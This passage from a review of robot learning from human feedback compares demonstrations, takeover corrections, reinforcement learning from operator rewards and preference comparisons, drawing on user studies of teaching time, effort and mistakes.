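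The policy learned from 37 hours of folding data, including corrections that operators collected by letting it attempt each type of item and taking over when it got into trouble. It succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts on average, ranging from 75 percent for trousers to 100 percent for skirts and towels. A rival model, π₀, averaged 76.3 percent, but the two models also differ in design and pretraining, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of corrections.

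Su and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting model. They kept the shirt-folding data the same and increased the robot experience used to pretrain the model from 500 hours to 5,000. The success rate rose from 55 to 100 percent. When two trials of corrections disagree, the reason may therefore be the pretrained model rather than the teaching method.

### Corrections without a robot

*SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test on clothes. Operators never touch a robot, and instead do the task themselves with a pair of handheld grippers that carry cameras and have the same shape as the robot's. Meanwhile, a server feeds the camera images to the current policy to predict what the robot would do in the same situation.

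The system looks for moments when the operator and the policy disagree. It samples ten predictions from the policy and computes

score = average distance from operator to predictions − ½ × average distance between predictions

The second term allows for tasks that people can do in more than one way. Suppose all ten predictions agree with one another and lie 10 centimetres from the operator's hand. The score is 10. If five predictions match the operator exactly and the other five lie 20 centimetres away, the average distance to the operator is still 10, but the score falls to 4.4, because the policy might well have done the same as the operator. (The real distance also takes account of the gripper's angle and how far it is open.)

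When the score passes a threshold, the system flags that moment, and later training uses only the rest of the episode. A headset shows the operator the policy's predicted paths and marks places where its predictions differed from the operator's actions earlier. Xu and colleagues ask operators to stay near the predicted paths where they are reasonable and to correct them where they aren't.

The method combines features of demonstrations and corrections. Like a correction, it concentrates on the policy's weak points. But because the robot never acts, the data may miss situations that only the robot's own mistakes would create.

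With equal numbers of training episodes, the guided method beat ordinary handheld demonstrations on all five tasks. For folding clothes, the task progress score began at 0.83, fell to 0.78 with more ordinary demonstrations and rose to 1.00 with guidance. For towels, it began at 0.51 and rose to 0.64 with more ordinary demonstrations and to 0.95 with guidance. The score is based on fixed credit for milestones such as flattening the shirt and folding it, so a score of 1.00 means that the robot completed every stage, though its folds may not have been neat.

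But guided collection takes longer, because the system flags only about half of the attempts and the rest don't count. Xu and colleagues give collection times for stacking cubes, a task on which they also tried ordinary takeovers with a real robot. The table below compares the methods by time, assuming that an ordinary handheld demonstration takes 30 seconds, the same as a guided attempt.

| Method for stacking cubes | Rounds | Collection time | Task progress |
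| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeovers on a robot | 1 | 150 min | 0.84 |
| Ordinary handheld demonstrations | 4 | about 200 min | 0.79 |
| Guided handheld corrections | 2 | about 200 min | 0.74 |
| Guided handheld corrections | 4 | about 400 min | 0.94 |
| Takeovers on a robot | 3 | 450 min | 0.88 |

In the first few hours, takeovers on the robot were the best use of the operator's time. Guided handheld collection did no better than ordinary demonstrations at 200 minutes, but it had the highest score by the end. The gaps are small and come from only one task, so the order could easily change in another trial. A lab can also buy more handheld devices far more cheaply than more robots, an advantage the table leaves out.

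### When corrections make a policy worse

Xu and colleagues also tried their method without the headset guidance, so operators corrected the policy however they thought best. After one round, success at folding clothes fell from 80 to 40 percent, and success at stacking cubes fell from 40 to 15 percent. With guidance, the same starting policies improved to 90 and 55 percent.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to unguided operators doing the task in ways too different from the policy's own. If a policy has learned to flatten a shirt from the collar down and the operator always works from the hem up, training on the new data can weaken the old behavior before it establishes the new one. In both conditions, half of the training data came from earlier rounds, so mixing in old data wasn't enough to prevent the damage.

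*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. The starting policy plugged in a phone charger in 90.0 percent of attempts. After it was trained to imitate an operator's aggregated corrections, it succeeded in only 63.3 percent. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so luck in the testing is unlikely to explain the drop, although one training run might have gone badly. An hour of corrections could therefore make a good policy worse, so an operator should test the new policy before replacing the old one.

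Trials also differ in which parts of a corrected episode they keep. *DexHiL* keeps only the final recovery, but *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) got better results by keeping the whole episode. Its team first trained a mobile robot on recordings of people wearing cameras and grippers, then collected two rounds of 60 corrected robot attempts each at folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket.

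| Robot data added to the human recordings | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole corrected attempts | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Takeover segments only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |

The percentages are average task progress. The wearable devices recorded how people moved but not how hard they pushed, which matters for tucking in a tab on a cardboard box. The corrected attempts were the policy's first examples of commands that had worked on the robot itself, so the robot's own successful steps were probably worth keeping. In *DexHiL*, the first demonstrations already came from the robot, which may be why discarding the robot's own steps did less harm. Liu and colleagues did not compare corrections with extra demonstrations, so they show that corrections improved a policy that could barely start these tasks, but not that corrections were the quickest way to improve it.

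A few corrections may teach the robot very little beyond the exact situation in which the operator gave them. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. The model improved when an attempt began exactly as the corrected one had, but not when the objects had moved or the kitchen was different.

Their alternative is to work out the reason for each correction. The operator also describes the problem in words, for example by asking the robot to keep a mug upright while putting it on a plate. A vision-language model then writes this rule as a short program that determines when the rule applies and calculates a penalty for breaking it. The system checks that the penalty was higher just before the takeover than during the correction, and rewrites the program if it wasn't. When the rule applies,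 the robot predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The original policy doesn't change, so the corrections can't damage what it has learned.

In a simulated task with a coffee mug, this method reached 84 percent success with eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28 percent with at least as many. On a real robot, its task progress averaged 61.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. The method works only when the reason for a correction is a visible relation between objects, so it would help with a mug that tilts too far but not with a grip that is too weak.

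### Rewards for robots that practise

A policy that only imitates corrections is unlikely to become better than the operator. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that does, but it needs a reward. Researchers have obtained one from image classifiers, operators' labels and programs that measure the result.

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known early system of this type. An operator takes over when the robot is likely to fail, and a classifier trained to recognise success in camera images supplies the reward. The system stores everything that happens in one dataset and demonstrations and corrections in another, and it draws half of each training batch from each dataset. The robot can depart from a correction if it finds something that earns more reward. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success on tasks such as precise assembly after one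 to two and a half hours of training.

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task instead of starting from a vision-language-action model. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on two of their own tasks with fewer than a hundred episodes each, it never succeeded, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90 percent of the time. Their tasks took up to a minute, so this mostly shows how much a pretrained model helps with long tasks when there is little time to practise.

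Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π*₀.₆ model (November 2025) on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. Operators label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns from these labels to estimate how well an attempt is going. The system uses these estimates to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected.

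The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a tag that shows whether each action had a high advantage. Corrections always get the high-advantage tag. When the robot is deployed, its instructions include this tag, so it produces the better behaviour. The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks the method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Because the method uses several types of data at once, these results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

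Zhu and colleagues used a simpler reward to finish the two marker tasks that imitation had left incomplete. The operator marked each attempt as a success (0 points) or a failure (−1). The system froze the policy and trained a small network to adjust its actions. This network changed nine numbers that describe coordinated hand movements, rather than adjusting the 20 joints of a hand individually. Another network had learned this description from recordings.

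Success at rotating the marker rose from 50 to 100 percent after 100 attempts, and success at passing it between hands rose from 70 to 100 percent after 150. When the network adjusted the joints directly, the success rates ended at 50 and 80 percent.

An operator can supervise 100 of these attempts in about 1.2 hours, less time than 100 demonstrations take. The same hours of extra demonstrations would have brought the rotation task to only about 55 percent, and the same hours of extra corrections would have brought the passing task to about 75 percent. So in this trial, the best use of the last hour or two was to let the robot practise and tell it whether it had succeeded.

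Practice helps only if the policy is already fairly good. Zhu and colleagues saw little benefit from it when the starting policy succeeded less than about 20 percent of the time, and consistent benefit above about 50 percent. After 200 demonstrations, the robot passed the marker between its hands only 10 percent of the time, so practice alone would probably have failed. Corrections raised the success rate enough for practice to improve it further.

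### Learning where the operator is consistent

*BEE* starts from the observation that an operator's corrections are more consistent in some respects than in others. Someone plugging in a charger must get its angle right every time, but may hold the elbow in a slightly different place on each attempt. A policy that imitates every detail will copy these incidental differences as well as what the task requires.

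The method has three steps:

1. The frozen vision-language-action model proposes an action. For each takeover, the system stores both this proposal and what the operator did instead.
2. A second network learns to predict the operator's correction to any proposal. For each part of the action, such as the movement of one joint, it predicts an average correction and a spread, σ.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the proposal to earn more reward, subject to a limit on how far the result may be from the predicted correction.

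The limit is

(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

Here aᵢ is the chosen value for part i of the action, hᵢ is the network's prediction of what the operator would have chosen, and D is the number of parts. Suppose there are two joints, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3. If the first joint is 0.1 away from the predicted correction, it adds 0.5 to the sum and breaks the limit by itself. The same difference in the second joint adds 0.06. The policy must therefore follow the operator closely in the first joint but has much more freedom in the second. The system enforces the limit with a penalty that grows in situations where the policy keeps breaking it, so the limit isn't absolute.

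On the phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections was about three times as large for the most variable arm joint as for the most consistent one. The penalty for a given departure from the operator's behaviour can thus be up to nine times as large in one joint as in another.

For charging the phone and hanging a snack packet on a rack, an operator gave the reward by pressing a button when the robot succeeded. For aligning a piece of cloth with a frame, a vision program measured the overlap (the area the cloth and frame share, divided by the total area they cover) and rewarded every improvement. The trial counted the alignment as successful if the overlap passed 85 percent. A program can score this cloth task because the goal is a particular position, not a neat appearance.

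The table compares *BEE* with its starting policy and with RL Token, a method that also uses corrections but doesn't distinguish their consistent parts from their variable ones.

| Task | Starting policy | RL Token | *BEE* | Operator's share of control while *BEE* trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charging a phone | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
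| Aligning cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |

Both learning methods had 90 episodes per task, about 20 of them corrections collected in advance. RL Token later reached 96.7 percent on phone charging, but it needed about three times as much practice. For the phone and the cloth, the success rates cover only the final, precise part of the task.

The snack task gives the clearest evidence that the details of the method matter. Zhao and colleagues tried one version that kept the reinforcement learning but trained the policy directly on the raw corrections, and another that used a single limit for all parts of the action. Both were much worse than the full method at hanging the packet. The corrections contained useful information, but the robot needed a way to separate what the operator intended from what was incidental.

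Giving corrections can also be demanding work. While the robot learned to align cloth, the operator was in control nearly two thirds of the time, which is not far from giving a demonstration. *BEE* shows how to get more out of corrections, but it doesn't show that they are a better use of the operator's time than demonstrations, because no version of the policy received the same hours of additional demonstrations. However, the starting policies had already learned from between 200 and 900 demonstrations per task, and the one for the snack packet had never succeeded. For that task, at least, it would be surprising if another 90 demonstrations had done as well as the corrections.

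### Preferences on the same robots

None of these trials tuned its robot on people's preferences, so they can't show whether the operator's time would have been better spent comparing attempts than correcting them. Preference tuning has been used on vision-language-action models, and Zhao and colleagues cite *GRAPE* (2024) as an example. Comparisons seem best suited to tasks like folding clothes, where the robot already completes most attempts but the results could be neater. A takeover can't improve a shirt that the robot has already folded. But an operator who has to watch every attempt to label it a success or a failure could also say which of the last two shirts looked better, which would add only a few seconds to each attempt.

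## Studies of people as teachers

Studies that measure people's time, effort and mistakes support the intuition that comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but only in some settings. Part of the case for comparisons rests on this intuition. For example, choosing the neater of two folded shirts sounds much easier than folding one by controlling a pair of robot arms.

### Showing, choosing and grading

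In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 72 people recruited online teach a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags. Each person used four methods, five times each: flying the lander with a keyboard, giving a video of a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two videos, and marking the best part of a single video with a slider. Another 72 people did the equivalent tasks with captions for photographs.

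The lander group took longer to choose between two videos than to fly a landing, and they were less confident in their choices than in their flying. Overall, they liked flying best and choosing between videos second. The caption group liked giving a thumbs up or down best, followed by choosing between two captions and then typing a caption.

Some of the difference in time is unavoidable, because two videos take twice as long to watch as one. Koppol and colleagues also didn't measure how good the landings were or train an agent on any of the feedback, and people can feel confident about a demonstration that would teach an agent very little. Still, their results count against the assumption that a job is easy because it needs only one click.

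Marking the best part of an example gives detail that a plain comparison leaves out, but in both groups it was the slowest and most frustrating method, and people rated it the hardest. Koppol and colleagues put this method in the same family as corrections, but nobody in the study took over the controls, so the result doesn't show that takeovers are equally unpleasant.

### One demonstration, then well-chosen questions

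If demonstrations and comparisons are hard in different ways, a teacher might do best to give a few of each. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) built DemPref, a system that learns from both. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features and learns the weights. For a robot hand, the features might include its distance from its goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle.

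The system starts with a probability for every possible set of reward weights. A demonstration raises the probability of the weights that would give the demonstrated movement a high reward. The system then generates pairs of movements, asks the person to choose one from each pair, and updates the probabilities after every answer.

The difficult part is deciding which pairs to show. An older method looked for pairs where the robot couldn't predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical movements is a perfect solution by that standard, although the answer would be worthless. Their replacement maximises

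information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot gives each answer a 50 percent chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the two movements look the same to the person, their answer is also a coin toss, and the question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. If the person would answer consistently 90 percent of the time, their uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Asking a passenger to choose between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 miles an hour therefore yields little information, even if the robot cannot predict the answer. The system stops asking when the best remaining question would yield less information than the minimum that the designer has to set for asking it.

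Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration contributes the same information whenever it arrives, but the system can choose more informative questions if it already has a rough idea of the weights. In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task.

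Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each used one system that learned from five demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged that the robot did the task better with the second system, and they preferred that system for future use.

The researchers had chosen these quantities so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either system, so the gap with real people probably arose because they demonstrated badly. Many struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the robot that learned only from their demonstrations sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned to overvalue the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the test scenes.

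But people didn't find the combined system easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so a session included 11 minutes of waiting, and this study still used the older method of choosing questions. A second study tested 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the robot arm. Questions chosen by the new method were easier to answer on all three tasks. Neither study compared people who began with a demonstration to people who only answered questions, so the evidence that a first demonstration helps comes from simulation.

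### How the controls change a demonstration

The keyboard caused much of the trouble in that study. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the controls matter. Eight people each taught a robot arm three tasks in three ways: moving the arm by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures tracked by a sensor. The robot replayed each of the 168 recordings at least three times, except for a few that were unsafe to repeat. The table gives the average length of a demonstration and the share of replays that succeeded.

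| Task | Moving the arm by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop a peg into a bowl | 17 s, 88% | 26 s, 99% | 38 s, 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% | 39 s, 80% | 42 s, 72% |
| Wrap a cable round a fixture | 24 s, 58% | 65 s, 53% | 75 s, 49% |

Picking up a peg needs little more than a straight downward movement, which suits a joystick. The other tasks required people to turn the gripper while moving it, which they could only do as a series of separate movements with a joystick. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental demand at 3.9 for the joystick and 1.7 for moving the arm by hand. All of them said moving the arm by hand was the easiest method.

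These success rates show whether a recording works when the robot repeats it in the same scene. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, also trained policies. One person recorded 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks with each of three methods: moving the arm by hand, a virtual-reality controller, and a spacemouse (a knob that the user pushes and twists). Because one person recorded them all, differences in skill between people did not affect the comparison.

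Policies trained on the hand-guided recordings did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They did worst at pressing the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle, because hand guidance doesn't record how hard the person presses. While a person is moving the arm, the robot records positions but gives no commands, and the person's hands are in the camera's view, so the robot has to repeat the movement alone to produce usable training data. Without a record of force, the first replay failed to work the pump, and the workaround made the commands jerky.

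Replaying also uses up much of the time that hand guidance saves. If the robot repeats each movement at its original speed, one of Vanc and colleagues' peg demonstrations takes 35 seconds of robot time, more than with the joystick. The cable demonstration takes 48 seconds, still less than with the joystick. Someone also has to reset the scene between the demonstration and the replay.

Li and colleagues asked 12 students, half of them experienced in training robots, to try all three methods. The students felt ready to move the arm by hand after less practice than the other methods required, and found it less mentally demanding but more tiring. Most said they would use one of the other methods to collect a large dataset.

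Combining hand-guided demonstrations with those from other devices may work better than using either alone. The hand-guided movements were more consistent, while those from the other devices covered a wider range of positions. The mathematical analysis suggested that both properties help. Policies trained on a mixture of hand-guided and virtual-reality demonstrations succeeded about 20 percent more often on average than those trained on one type. But on the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations beat 100 hand-guided ones by only 5 percentage points, a difference of one success in 20 attempts.

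### Failed attempts and forgotten aims

In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) counted failed demonstrations as well as successful ones, though researchers usually count only the demonstrations they keep. Twenty-six people used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube around an obstacle until they had 10 successful demonstrations. The robot chose where each demonstration started. For half the participants, the starting points were close to the goal at first and gradually moved further away. For the other half, the robot picked the places where its estimates were least certain.

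The first group had a median of 5 failed attempts and the second 11. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each usable demonstration took between 1.5 and 2.1 times its own length to produce. The first group also needed less than half as much time overall, although pushing a cube a short distance is naturally quicker and easier. Both groups rated the workload about the same, and the researchers attributed this to the awkward joystick.

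The robot's requests may also have taught the teachers. When the participants later chose the starting positions themselves, the median improvement in the policy's success rate over their first, unguided attempt was 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. (Comparing the final success rates of the two groups would be less fair, because each group trained a different learning algorithm.)

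A successful demonstration can still leave out something the person cares about. For example, someone carrying a mug across a table may concentrate so hard on keeping it upright that they pass the laptop at 10 centimetres one time and 40 the next. The robot could conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate attention level for each feature:

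P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ is feature i of the rollout τ, such as total distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so if it is close to zero, the robot can't infer whether the person was indifferent or distracted.

The proposed remedy is to find features that vary a lot between demonstrations, exclude those that a language model labels irrelevant to the task, and ask about the rest by name. For example, the robot might say it is unsure how to handle its distance from the laptop, then ask for more demonstrations.

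Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm, giving three extra demonstrations at a time. They knew all four aims from the start: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. When the robot named the neglected aim, the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where the available movements range from 0 to 1. They worsened it by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far.

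These are small changes, and they probably overstate how much the explanation improved people's demonstrations. That's because the learner also gave extra weight to the named feature, which was justified only when it had told people what to attend to. The researchers supplied the right feature in every case, while a robot that had to identify the feature itself might sometimes ask about the wrong one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more demonstrations will fill a gap, since people who had just heard all four aims didn't reliably show the missing one until the robot pointed it out.

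### When people decide to step in

Methods that learn from corrections often assume that people step in when something is about to go wrong, and that leaving the robot alone means approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people behave this way. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. They believed that the robot was learning from them, but its movements were fixed in advance.

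If left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of its attempts for half the participants and in 25 percent for the other half. The robot also moved differently for each of three groups. One group saw short, efficient paths, another saw legible paths, which exaggerate the early part of the movement to show where the arm is going, and the third saw paths that first headed towards the wrong hole.

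People pushed the good robot, which moved legibly, earlier than the poor one: after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16 percent of the path left, compared with 14.8 seconds and 4 percent. Wang and colleagues had expected people to push the good robot later because they would trust it for longer. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of this result, since they treat every push as independent although the pushes came from only 10 people per group.

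Systems like Sirius reduce the influence of the robot's actions just before a person takes over. If people wait longer to take over from a poor robot, the recording contains more of its mistake, so a fixed window before the takeover that suits a good robot may be too short for a poor one.

The study also reports how often people failed to step in, but its figures for the poor robot seem inconsistent. People reportedly missed 11.3 percent of the poor robot's failures and 2.8 percent of the good robot's. The poor robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts. Missing 11.3 percent of these would leave about five uncorrected failures and at most 16 uncorrected successes, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts would be failures. The paper reports that only 4.1 percent were.

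The most likely explanation is that the labels of the two measures were switched, since swapping them back makes the figures match the design closely. If so, people missed 4.1 percent of the poor robot's failures and 7.1 percent of the good robot's, a difference in the direction the researchers had originally predicted. The other two figures, 11.3 percent for the poor robot and 2.8 percent for the good one, would be the share of uncorrected attempts that were really failures. A learner that treats a lack of correction as approval would then be wrong about four times as often with the poor robot, mostly because that robot fails more.

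Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to step in. Each group had so few people that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### What a push was for

When a person pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the robot still has to infer the reason. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same movement also takes the arm further from the edge of the table, makes its path longer and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the purpose.

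Suppose the push moved the arm 20 centimetres further from the laptop and 15 centimetres further from the table's edge. A learner that weights each feature in proportion to how much it changed will attribute to the person a preference for avoiding both, in a ratio of four to three. If the laptop is in the middle of the table the next day, the learned penalty for being near the edge will move the arm towards the laptop.

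The error can be worse if the person's real purpose isn't among the robot's features. The person may have pushed the arm because it was carrying an open cup, and wouldn't have minded if the cup had a lid. A robot with no feature for lids has to attribute the push to something else that changed, such as height or distance. More pushes of the same kind will make it more confident in the wrong explanation.

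Ngui and colleagues describe two earlier remedies. One is to update only the feature that changed most. In the example, this would correctly pick the laptop, but only because that feature happened to change most. The other is to estimate how well the known features can explain the push, which lets a robot recognise that it may be missing a feature.

They propose letting the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person, wearing a headset, moves virtual objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving the laptop makes it acceptable, the person wasn't objecting to the path's length or the arm's posture, because neither changed. The person can also swap a full cup for an empty one, a change they couldn't express by pushing the arm.

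In a simulated test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. None of the models could tell from the arm's movements which object mattered. With edits to the scene, one of the new models learned roughly the right area to avoid, and two others learned an area that was too wide.

The researchers made all these edits themselves, so other people's edits might be less clear. Someone might move the cup only because it was in the way of the laptop. Scene edits also can't show that a robot is moving too fast, so they would have to supplement pushes. Ngui and colleagues note that Mehta and Losey have built a learner that accepts pushes, demonstrations and comparisons together, and edits could be a fourth input to such a system.

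### Reading a correction as a series of preferences

A correction also says something about the moments before and after it. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into many small comparisons. The learner gives every moment a value V, and the probability that a person prefers moment a to moment b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / 0.1)

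As in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of takeovers, Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A difference in value of 0.1 gives an 84 percent chance of preferring the better moment.

The path the person chooses after stepping in should be better than the one the robot had planned, so the method compares the two at 30 matching points. The robot's behaviour was presumably getting worse before the person stepped in, so the method also treats each moment in that period as better than the next. With ten moments recorded a second, a correction after 13 seconds yields about 130 of these earlier comparisons, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

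Wang and Fitzgerald tested the method on 876 corrections from a dataset of 120 people supervising the same kind of robot. Comparisons from after the correction best revealed which target the person had in mind. Comparisons from before it best predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2. Using both kinds worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections the learner had not been trained on.

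The assumption that the value falls steadily will sometimes be wrong. For example, an agent that climbs to a perfect ledge and then walks past it was doing well until the last moment, but the method would mark its climb as a decline. An alternative version let the value rise to a peak before falling, but it did worse on this dataset.

The test also leaves out the most hesitant supervisors, because it excludes corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's movement. In the earlier study, people on average waited past that cutoff before pushing the robot. Training also relied on the correct target, which a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't know. Nobody has yet used the learned values to train a robot, so it isn't clear how many future corrections they would save.

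### What judges are judging

The formulas for comparisons also make strong assumptions about people. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that treating people as rational apart from random noise is too simple, and that researchers need more realistic models of people to design and test their algorithms.

One thing the basic formula leaves out is a tie. Bıyık and colleagues extend it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can notice:

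P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The formula for P(B) swaps A and B, and the remaining probability goes to the answer "about equal". With δ = 1, a judge would call two equally good clips equal 46 percent of the time. If A is better by two points, the judge would choose A 73 percent of the time, B 5 percent, and "about equal" 22 percent. Under the basic formula, the same judge would have to choose one of the clips, and would choose B 12 percent of the time.

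Allowing ties therefore removes some wrong answers, as it did in simulations. The people in these studies always had to choose one option, so it is still unknown whether real ties follow the formula. BASALT's judges, by contrast, could declare a draw and often did.

A less obvious assumption is that people judge clips by adding up the reward in each. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, and a judge compares two clips of 40 steps. In the first the agent walks straight towards the goal, and in the second it walks directly away. Both clips have a total reward of −40, so the usual formula predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either, but almost anyone would choose the first.

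An alternative is to score each decision by its regret, or how much worse it is than the best available choice. A step towards the goal has a regret of zero, while a step away has a regret of two, one for the wasted step and one for the step needed to undo it. The second clip therefore has a total regret of 80, and the judge should nearly always reject it. Christiano and colleagues' Enduro judges behaved more like this when they favoured progress towards overtaking.

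The difference matters most for short clips, which often end before the reward arrives. It also affects how to interpret experiments with simulated teachers. A program that only adds up the reward in each clip is a worse teacher than a person in this respect, even if it never makes a mistake by that measure.

### Measured time per label

The studies behind these figures used different tasks and counted different parts of the job, so the rows aren't a ranking.

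| Signal | Task | Average time | What the time includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration, moving the arm by hand | Peg, probe and cable (Vanc and colleagues) | 17 to 24 s | Recording only, without the replay |
| Demonstration, joystick | The same three tasks | 26 to 65 s | Recording only |
| Demonstration, hand gestures | The same three tasks | 38 to 75 s | Recording only |
| Demonstration, keyboard and mouse | Minecraft waterfall (Milani and colleagues) | 84 s | Playing the game |
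| Comparison of short clips | Simulated robots and Atari games (Christiano and colleagues) | 3 to 5 s | Watching and choosing |
| Comparison of whole rollouts | Minecraft waterfall (Milani and colleagues) | 296 s | Watching, several questions and a written reason |
| Correction by pushing the arm | Coloured shapes, legible motion (Wang and colleagues) | 13.6 to 14.8 s | Watching before the push, but not the push itself |
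| Correction by takeover | Tissue and plush toy (Han and colleagues) | About 3 s | Controlling the robot, without the watching |

The two correction rows cover different halves of the same job, and neither includes resetting the scene or watching attempts that needed no correction. Zhu and colleagues' estimates for their marker tasks include both, and come to about 140 seconds for a correction and 72 for a demonstration.
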